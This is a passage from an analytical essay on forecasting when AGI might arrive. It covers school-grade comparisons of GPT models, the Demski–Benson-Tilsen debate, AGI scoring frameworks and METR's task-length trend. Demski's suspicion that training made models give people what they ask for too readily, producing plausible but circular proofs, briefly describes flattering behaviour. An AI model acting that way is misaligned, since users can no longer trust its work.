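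P(AGI within 7 years) = P(progress as fast as language models') × P(that much progress is enough)

The history of language models bears on the first factor. Of the three completed cases in the table, one took no more than seven years. After s successes in n cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next case a (s + 1) / (n + 2) chance of success, here 2/5, or 40%. This is very rough, because Byrnes and Bouchard picked the cases to make their points and the endpoints aren't equally impressive. But with one fast case, the rule gives less than 10% only if there are at least 18 slow ones.

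The second factor is a guess about how far away AGI is. If progress as large as that made with language models has a 50% chance of being enough for AGI, the answer is 20%. If it has a 10% chance, the answer is 4%, and Bouchard's strong claim still holds. The answer falls below 0.1% only if the chance is less than 1 in 400. Bouchard's detailed criticisms of language models can't justify a chance that low, because they describe shortcomings that a successor might not share.

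Bouchard did give one reason that could apply to any successor, which is that AGI may need as much computation as a human brain. A common estimate for the brain is about 10^18 operations a second, roughly what each of the three fastest supercomputers can do. An AI company could afford that, but most researchers with an untested idea could not. Bouchard also cited an estimate that matching the brain would take between 300 and 300 billion times as much electricity as the United States uses. But Byrnes believes that the brain does much less computation than today's language models, in which case researchers already have more than enough computing power to test a successor. Bouchard admitted to not knowing which estimate was correct, and odds of 1 in 400 are far too confident given that much uncertainty.

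## Comparing successive GPT models to school and university students

Byrnes used the history of language models only to show how fast an approach to AI can develop. Others extrapolate from the same history to estimate when models will reach expert level. That requires a scale that covers both GPT-2 and a human expert, and the school system is a popular choice.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the comparison in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He matched GPT-2 with a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, with a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027, probably to models that outperform people with PhDs. He called that AGI, meaning AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Abram Demski opened his 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen by giving a similar list, but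 he placed the models at higher levels of education.

| Model | Released | Aschenbrenner's grade | Demski's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Not graded | Elementary school |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Preschool | Middle school |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Elementary school | High school |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Smart high-school student | Undergraduate in all subjects |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Not graded | Graduate student in all subjects |

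Demski inferred that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, it would soon surpass the best people in every field. He added that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level.

People who bet against such trends have often lost. In January 2023, after GPT-3.5 got a D on his economics midterm, Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on one by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. Aschenbrenner also cites MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The best models solved about 5% of them in 2021, and its creators thought that larger models alone would not be enough to do well on it. Models reached 50% within about a year and over 90% by 2024.

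### Why the steps may not be equal

School grades rank students but don't measure how far apart they are. Suppose we give preschool 0 points, elementary school 10, high school 20 and expert level 30. On Aschenbrenner's grades, AI rose from preschool to high school in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a gain of 20 points. At that rate, it would reach expert level in two more years. But the grades are equally consistent with giving expert level 100 points, which would make the wait 16 years.

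Aschenbrenner in effect measured AI progress in years of human age when he remarked that AI was developing at roughly three times the pace of a child. But a year of age stands for a much larger gain in ability in childhood than in adulthood. If a preschooler is 4 and a high-school student is 17, AI aged 13 years in four. At that pace, it would be 30 after another four years, the age of many young scientists, which fits his forecast for 2027. Four years later it would be 43, but nobody thinks a 43-year-old scientist is as far ahead of a 30-year-old one as a high-school student is ahead of a preschooler.

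If each step on Demski's list of grades represents four years of growing up, GPT-2 and GPT-4 are eight years apart, not thirteen. On that scale, AI gained about six years of age per calendar year between GPT-1 and GPT-2, but only about one and a half between GPT-3 and GPT-4. We can't tell from the list whether progress slowed down and then recovered or whether the steps are unequal.

Aschenbrenner also measured progress by *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He estimated that it grew between 30,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and expected it to grow about 100,000-fold again by the end of 2027. Effective compute is a much better scale than school grades because we can multiply and divide its units. But he still had to assume that the next increase would add as much ability as the last one, and he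 used the grades to describe how much the last one had added.

### Why a grade means less for a model

A teenager who passes a high-school algebra exam can almost certainly also count, remember yesterday's lesson and run a simple errand. We can infer this because these abilities develop together in people, but they often don't in language models. Demski pointed out that GPT-4 did very well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, while still making elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic. A reader of the debate added that Anthropic's model Claude had run a vending-machine business far worse than a high-school student would.

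Aschenbrenner's grading made the models look more evenly capable than they were. He asked what would have been impressive from a child, so a model's grade reflected its best work, whereas teachers usually grade pupils on what they can do reliably. One of his samples of GPT-2's writing, for example, was the best of ten attempts. *Situational Awareness* does call the comparison "highly imperfect" and GPT-4 "somewhat uneven", but attributes most of the gaps to fixable handicaps, such as having no long-term memory.

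Benson-Tilsen raises a more fundamental objection in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He says that when a person talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that they would recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting and have some sense of what changes if we drop one of the assumptions. He says this inference fails for language models because developers have optimised them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with examples. A model can therefore produce the right sentences without the understanding a person would need to produce them.

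Demski agreed that the comparison fails in some important respects, but he still expected AI in 2027 to resemble a smart PhD student about as much as GPT-4 had resembled a smart high-school student. This claim is more careful than Aschenbrenner's because it allows that the models' abilities may remain uneven. But it doesn't imply AGI, since the models could still lack whatever enables a PhD student to do original research.

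### From many tasks to novel ones

Benson-Tilsen suggested three unstated premises that might take people from the many new tasks AI can do to truly novel ones:

- AI has been succeeding at more and more novel tasks, and this trend will continue.
- AI isn't very creative, but it can help human researchers build a creative AI within a few years.
- AI is already fully creative.

Demski relied on the first two. He thought models were already slightly creative and would become more so, and that they could speed up research in the meantime. Benson-Tilsen wanted a reason to believe in the trend. He compared extrapolating it to watching the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become much more powerful, but only because engineers invented other ways to drive them.

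Benson-Tilsen's comparison with a bridge, which doesn't stand up merely because nothing prevents it, answers the claim that no obstacles to AGI remain. He also considered cases where it is reasonable to expect success unless something gets in the way. Animal breeders can improve a herd without understanding genetics, and engineers can usually trust a small change to a familiar design. Both start from something that already works, but Benson-Tilsen argued that AI researchers don't, because nobody has built an AGI.

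One could answer that the models start from an enormous store of human writing. Benson-Tilsen replied that people mostly write down their conclusions and leave out the many failed ideas and small corrections that led to them, so a model trained on the text doesn't learn how people made the discoveries. This is a good reason to doubt that imitation alone will produce a scientist, but it applies less to models that also learn from their own attempts at problems.

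Another version of the claim is that so many people are now working on AGI that somebody will find whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a reason to expect AGI eventually. He objects to people using it to show that we already know enough to build it, because they are relying on someone else to make a discovery they say isn't needed.

He gave a similar answer to people who say that we need just one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or *self-play*, in which an AI improves by playing against itself. Researchers may well produce some version of it, but the first version of an idea is rarely the most powerful. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by self-play, and children also learn by playing, but Benson-Tilsen thinks children's play involves many more ideas than a game against a copy of oneself. AlphaZero therefore doesn't show that researchers can already get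 everything from self-play that a child gets from play.

A participant in an earlier live discussion compared the dispute to whack-a-mole because whenever Demski proposed a fix for one shortcoming, another appeared. Demski replied that AI researchers can fail as often as they like and try again, so they don't need to foresee every shortcoming. That is a fair answer to the question of whether AGI will ever arrive, but a forecast for 2030 also depends on how many shortcomings are left and how long each takes to fix.

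### What AI's success shows about the task

When AI does something impressive, most people conclude that AI is more capable than they had thought. Benson-Tilsen says they should also conclude that the task needs less general intelligence than they had thought, and that many people fail to do so. Yudkowsky had made the same point about Deep Blue's victory at chess in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He added that the first impressive tasks AI accomplishes will tend to be the ones whose difficulty we overestimated most.

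Suppose you are 60% sure that a task needs general ability. You give AI a 5% chance of succeeding at it now if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. AI then succeeds. The probability that the task needs general ability becomes

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.03 / 0.15 = 20%

So your confidence falls from 60% to 20%. The success is still good evidence that the AI has general ability. If you gave that a 5% chance beforehand, and an AI with general ability would be certain to succeed, the chance is now 0.05 / 0.15, or about 33%. Someone who had been certain that the task needed general ability, and never reconsidered, would now say 100%.

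The same arithmetic limits how often a critic can say that a task was easier than it looked. A second success with the same odds, on an unrelated task, would raise the 33% to about 83%. The critic can resist this if the two tasks share a feature that makes both easier for AI, such as answers that a computer can check. In this simple model, an AI with general ability never fails, so a single clear failure at something any general intelligence could do would reduce the figure to zero.

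It also matters how the AI succeeded. Yudkowsky judged AlphaGo's victory at Go differently from Deep Blue's at chess because AlphaGo relied on fairly general learning methods. He concluded mainly that those methods went further than he had expected, not that Go was easy. In the example, if AI had only a 10% chance of succeeding at a task that doesn't need general ability, the 60% would fall to 43% instead of 20%. Deep Blue's engineers knew how their program chose its moves, but nobody can easily see how a language model reaches its answers. People can therefore disagree about whether an exam result is more like Deep Blue's victory or AlphaGo's.

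Demski agreed that an update like this was due. He had expected an AI that conversed so fluently to understand much more than these models did. He suggested that fluency might need less intelligence than he had thought, or that the other abilities might be on their way and these models were like the first aeroplanes. He also warned that people can keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. That warning is fair, but it doesn't help decide which explanation is right.

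### How training methods raised the ceiling

Demski had said that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski called this a good and important point and said it invalidated his argument from school grades, "at least as written". If models advanced from elementary school to graduate school level by imitating people, that progress is little evidence that they will surpass the people they imitate.

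Aschenbrenner had warned of a related problem, that developers were running out of text. One leading model had already trained on about half of the text left in a large copy of the web after simple deduplication. He saw a very real chance that progress would stall, but guessed that the laboratories would find a way around the shortage. His example was AlphaGo, which learned first by imitating expert players and then by playing millions of games against itself, and went on to play a brilliant move that no human would have chosen. He thought that language models needed an equivalent of the self-play stage.

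Demski's new argument relied on the two changes in training methods since 2022, each of which raised the limit on what a model could learn:

1. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people have written a lot about.
2. With training on people's ratings, the limit became how well people can judge answers, and they can often recognise a better answer than they could write.
3. With training on checkable problems, the model tries many lines of reasoning, and the developers train it further on those that work. The limit is now whatever we can test, which may be far above human level.

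Demski also argued that a model could be extremely capable without much creativity. If it drew every conclusion that follows from combining what people already know, it would answer questions better than any expert. He granted that the models of 2025 were far from this, since they often failed to apply textbook knowledge to a slightly unusual question. He hoped that larger models and better training would help, and cited a competition called BabyLM, in which researchers had matched GPT-2 using about as much text as a person encounters. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because they had only matched GPT-2. Demski thought that was a good result for such small budgets, and evidence that language models don't inherently need vastly more data than people do.

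Demski also argued that AI doesn't have to become creative by itself, as long as it becomes good enough to speed up research. He thought AI researchers had always had more ideas than they could build. A professor might have a plan that would take several generations of students thirty years to carry out. If AI could write the code in a few weeks, researchers could try all the neglected ideas and learn from the results much sooner.

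Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but probably not by much more than a factor of two. He thought AGI requires a kind of idea that most researchers never have, and that ten times as much spare time wouldn't produce ten times as many of these ideas. He also doubted that the laboratories were looking for them, and if they weren't, working faster wouldn't bring them closer to AGI. Demski found this unpersuasive because AI had so far improved through many smaller advances. The evidence supports Demski's account of past progress, but it doesn't settle their disagreement about whether AGI needs a different kind of advance.

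By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his probability for 2030 from 50 or 60% to about 30%. He was forecasting an AI that can do almost anything better than people, which goes beyond AGI. He reasoned that laboratories had found a major new training method only about once every two years, so they would probably find just one or two more before AI became a serious help with research. He would give no more than 10% if the only change before July 2030 were larger training runs, even runs 568 times the size. Most of his 30% therefore came from methods that nobody had invented yet. Benson-Tilsen still thought 30% was too high, because it required both that little was missing and that the laboratories were working on the missing parts.

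### The mathematical results of 2026

Demski conceded in July 2025 that models were bad at new mathematics. When he asked one to prove a new theorem, it usually wrote a plausible proof with a basic error, often assuming what it was supposed to prove. Newer models made the same errors in ways that were harder to spot. He suspected that training had made the models give people what they asked for too readily, and that better training could fix this.

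Within about a year, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem, in May 2026. AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous algebra problem, in July (Roytburg, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, 2026). By then AI agents had found software-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in a couple of months, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and its Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. Matt Baker, a mathematician, complained in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in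 mathematics* (2026) that news of another breakthrough kept arriving before he could finish his post.

These results refute the claim that language models can't prove anything new. They also answer Demski's complaint about hidden errors, because OpenAI wrote its ten proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and would reject a circular proof. We know less about how reliable the models are. OpenAI spent under $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that it did not disclose how many other problems it spent that much on and failed to solve.

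Mathematicians had not expected this. In July 2025 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He mentioned long-term planning and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles. By February 2026 he admitted that he had misjudged even the models that already existed, and expected to lose a bet he had made at odds of 3:1 (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026).

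Benson-Tilsen's own prediction is harder to refute. In the debate he repeated an earlier forecast that, for the next few years, language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical *concepts* that mathematicians find as interesting as human-invented ones. He also predicted that they wouldn't do insightful science on their own, or match the performance of the models of the time when trained on 300 times less data. A model can prove a theorem using existing concepts, so the proofs of 2026 don't contradict his forecast about concepts. He distinguished concepts from proofs before those results came in, so he didn't change his criteria on this point to fit them.

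People on both sides of the argument still draw that distinction. Litt wrote in February that the models were not yet as original as the best mathematicians, and asked whether one could invent something like a *scheme*, a concept that transformed modern geometry. Noam Brown of OpenAI said of the company's own model that "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Benjamin Collas's *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. That is mainly a point about what mathematics is for, though, and it doesn't show that AI lacks understanding.

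Both debaters have since commented on AI's discoveries in mathematics, though not on the largest ones. A reader brought up AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and software keeps the ones that score best. It had found a way to multiply certain matrices with fewer multiplications than any known method. Demski was not surprised, and thought it unclear how far this kind of guided search could go. Another reader later asked Benson-Tilsen whether AI's solutions to two open problems posed by Paul Erdős had changed his mind. He replied that they had changed it very little, and that the results were hard to evaluate.

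The proofs of 2026 fit Demski's account of training well. He had said that models could go beyond human level wherever we can test their answers, and a computer can test a formal proof perfectly. The proofs are weaker evidence about models' ability to run a business or choose a research question, where it can take years to find out whether an answer was good. We also can't treat a dozen solved problems as independent successes, since one method for producing checkable proofs may account for them all.

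But Benson-Tilsen's explanation for AI's success also becomes less convincing the more often he uses it. Before 2026, hardly anyone thought a person could settle several famous conjectures without deep understanding. He can say these problems needed less of it than we thought, as chess did, but he needs to say what result would count against his explanation. He has said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many new concepts from AI and building theories on them. But he added that even this might not be much of a step toward general intelligence, which makes his prediction a weaker test.

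## Scoring AI as a percentage of AGI

No school grade corresponds to AGI. When Robin Hanson asked researchers what share of the distance their fields had covered, each had to imagine their own endpoint. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) tries to define a shared one by listing tests on which a score of 100% means AGI. Its 33 authors include Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, whose staff saw no remaining obstacles to AGI in 2023, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

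"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its list of ten abilities, which leaves out physical skills, comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points missing |
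|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Storing memories means learning and keeping new things, such as a grocery list from a conversation earlier in the day. Retrieval includes not making things up, and both models scored zero on this. Speed covers reading, arithmetic, reaction times and moving a mouse pointer.

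By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had published no scores for later models on their website. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 scores. AI has certainly improved since then. The research group Epoch AI's general capability index rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but nobody knows how to convert its points into percentages of AGI.

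### Extending the line to 100%

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. The linear formula gives

T = 29 × (100 − 57) / (57 − 27) ≈ 42 months

so AI would reach 100% in early 2029. The exponential formula gives about 22 months, or mid-2027.

The total can't keep rising in the same way, because each ability is capped at 10 points. Mathematics, together with reading and writing, accounted for 10 of the 30 points gained, and both abilities are now at their maximum. More than half of the points GPT-5 still lacks are in storage, retrieval and speed, where it scored no better than GPT-4. If each ability kept improving at its own past rate, reasoning would reach its maximum in about a year and working memory in about seven years, but storage, retrieval and speed would never reach theirs.

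But "never" is far too pessimistic. GPT-4 also scored zero for reasoning, vision and hearing, and 17 of the 30 points came from these three. A score near zero can rise quickly once developers work out how to add the missing ability. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles as going from unsolvable to solved in six months.

Models may also gain some of the missing points together. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text. This suggests that the models had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them, so better vision could raise the scores for reasoning and working memory too. Tasks that involve images account for at least 11 of the 43 missing points. But Bar-Hillel found in machine translation that the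 last few problems were the hardest, and the same may be true of AGI.

The date also depends on how one combines the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to using an average at all, because it lets excellent mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati uses a *generalized mean* instead:

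M(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + … + s10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s1 to s10 are the ten scores. With p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores pull the result down more. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from 1 to −1. The table applies the linear formula to Fourati's results and to two other ways of weighting the scores.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Date of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
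| Equal weights | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| Speed left out | 27% | 60% | Mid-2028 |
| Memory storage counts for half | 15% | 32% | 2035 |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% | 2036 |

Fourati's low figures don't necessarily mean that progress will be slow from here, because on a scale that weights weaknesses heavily, improving one weak area can raise the score sharply. If GPT-5's score for storage rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10 and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%. The geometric mean, which is what M(p) becomes as p approaches 0, would rise from 0 to 54%.

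### What the authors claim for the score

Hendrycks and colleagues don't extrapolate their scores. They say the two totals show both rapid progress and a substantial gap, but warn that a total "could be misleading". An AI could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits it, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. They also say the total doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

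Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, worked with Hiscott to assess how large an advance each gap would need. They thought ordinary engineering could probably close all of them except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough about as big as OpenAI's first reasoning model, but probably not one as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Khoja gave a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

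The linear formula reaches 95% in August 2028, which nearly matches Khoja's forecast. His forecast is still more useful, because he names the advances that have to happen. If ordinary engineering fails to fix vision, for example, we'll know well before 2028 that his forecast is likely to be wrong.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet attempt

An AI with a perfect score would not be AGI if the tests left out something AGI requires. Todd guesses in *Do we already have AGI?* that the tests do leave something out, because some abilities are hard to test. Steve Newman, the software engineer who wrote *AI is Racing Forward*, argued more fully for this kind of doubt in late 2024.

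Newman began by separating the pace of AI progress from the distance to AGI. He thought the pace was astonishing but AGI was still far off. Other people argued either that AI was advancing quickly and AGI was therefore near, or that AI had stalled and AGI was therefore far off.

He thought people underestimated the distance to AGI because they judged AI only on tasks it was able to attempt. He imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate. It turns out to follow preprogrammed plans and can't react to anyone, which people could not have learned from its list of medals.

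The ten abilities in the AGI score come from research on people, which makes a gap of this kind less likely but doesn't rule it out, because tests designed for people can leave out things that every person can do. Researchers also haven't agreed on one list. Five months after Hendrycks and colleagues published theirs, Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind wrote that there was no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI, and proposed their own ten abilities.

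### When the finish line recedes

In *The AI Progress Paradox*, Newman argues that people discover the full size of some problems only by solving parts of them. Developers can't learn how a driverless car handles windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and the car can't drive far enough to meet many fire crews until it can handle rubbish. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would put traffic cones on the cars to confuse them.

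Suppose developers believe that a car must handle 100 kinds of situation, and it can already handle 60. They solve 30 more, but during the extra driving they also discover 50 kinds they hadn't thought of. The car now handles 90 out of 150, so its score is still 60%. The estimated number remaining has grown from 40 to 60, even though the true number has fallen from 90 to 60.

Something similar may be happening with AI's memory. In August 2026, *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reported a score of 95.6% on an established test of long-term memory and called the test nearly saturated. Two months later, *DyadMem* (2026) introduced a test of how well AI remembers its work with a user. Proprietary models averaged 57.4% when they had to store and find the memories themselves. All the models did much better when given the right memories, scoring 79 to 96%.

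It isn't even clear how many of the ten points for storage such systems deserve. *Agent Zero Memory* describes software that keeps memories outside the language model and worked about equally well with eight different models. Hendrycks and colleagues regard looking things up in a database as a workaround that hides the lack of real long-term memory. A grader who cared only about results would probably award more points.

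Newman concluded that estimates based on AI's current abilities are always likely to be too optimistic. A forecaster who agrees should increase their estimate of the distance to AGI now, rather than after the next surprise. It is hard to know by how much, though, because the researchers in the surveys made the opposite mistake and mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

Critics can also use this argument to avoid ever admitting that AI has made progress. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and the news barely covered it. It jokes that AI is now supposed to write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, because "that's what it means to be human".

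The joke suggests a way to tell a newly discovered requirement from a raised standard, which is to check whether most people can do what is required. A self-driving car that drives into a fire scene can't do what human drivers do, so its developers have discovered a real requirement. Most people can't write prizewinning fiction, so anyone who demands it of AGI has raised the standard above the human level.

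We can also hold critics to what they said in advance. In late 2024 Newman listed five tasks that nobody could yet hand to an AI:

- **Planning a marketing campaign.** This example has probably fallen, at least if the task is to write the plan. Todd wrote in 2026 that AI could increasingly do office work that takes less than a day.
- **Reminiscing with an old friend.** AI can now recall earlier conversations with a user, but it has no shared past beyond them unless someone supplies the messages and photos.
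- **Troubleshooting an underperforming team.** This one still stands. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that a San Francisco shop run by an AI lost $62,000 in four months, during which the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately.
- **Managing a room full of third-graders.** This also still stands.
- **Writing a tightly plotted novel.** There is no agreed test for this.

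AI can now attempt more of these tasks than it could in 2024, so Newman's complaint that they were out of view is somewhat weaker. The shop is only one case, but it showed weaknesses in judgement that an exam on management might well have missed.

### Right once or right every time

The distance to AGI also depends on how reliable an AGI has to be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The paper calculated how often a model answers a question correctly on a single try, and how often the model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants in a group four times.

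| Model | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. If the tries were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right 0.97^16, or 61%, of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions.

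The two measures give different impressions of speed as well as distance. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-try score rose by 1 point, a gain small enough to be chance, and ended 2.2 points short of perfect. Closing that gap would take more than two further gains of the same size. The consistency score rose by 9 points and ended 7.6 points short, so it would need less than one further gain of that size.

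However, a perfect consistency score would be a strange definition of human level. People working alone with only pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, and Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether they could do so repeatedly. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of answering each of four variants correctly would get all four right only 68% of the time. The 86% therefore doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people. It also understates how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong.

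The exam is more informative about which abilities are still weak. The models almost always got logical deduction right, although people had the most trouble with it. The models had far more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, and about 73% of their wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Longer reasoning did little to improve vision. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. Vision was also one of GPT-5's weaker abilities in the AGI score, and these results suggest that developers won't fix it just by giving models more time to reason.

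## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

The length of the tasks a model can complete has no upper limit, unlike a benchmark score, which can't rise above 100%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and rates each model by the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, that length rose 34-fold, from 4 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, while the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues roughly doubled.

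Many forecasts of AI progress now start from METR's chart of these time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples, as the length of the task. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR then has each model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to its success rate:

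p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. METR then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

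The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, such as h × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80%. In early 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarises a METR report. That eightfold difference implies a β of 2/3. A model with this curve would succeed on about 84% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 100-hour tasks.

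METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work by itself. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew as little about each project as a new employee would, so someone already familiar with the work could probably do a "two-hour" task in less time.

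### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The table includes later measurements, which METR made with more than one version of its task collection.

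| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

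The doubling time has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

METR has also had to keep revising its tasks and methods. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, or about six and a half months. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. In May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

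METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

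The models did much worse on work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR measured the trend on problems whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest problems to train a model on. The completeness premise is doubtful because a model's horizon could keep doubling while its judgement improved much more slowly.

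### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon is h now and doubles every D months, the time until it reaches G is

T = D × log2(G / h)

The table starts from Opus 4.6's task length of 12 hours in February 2026. One endpoint is a working month of 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues used in their prediction. The other is 125 working years, which the AI Futures Project has associated with an AI that could fully automate coding.

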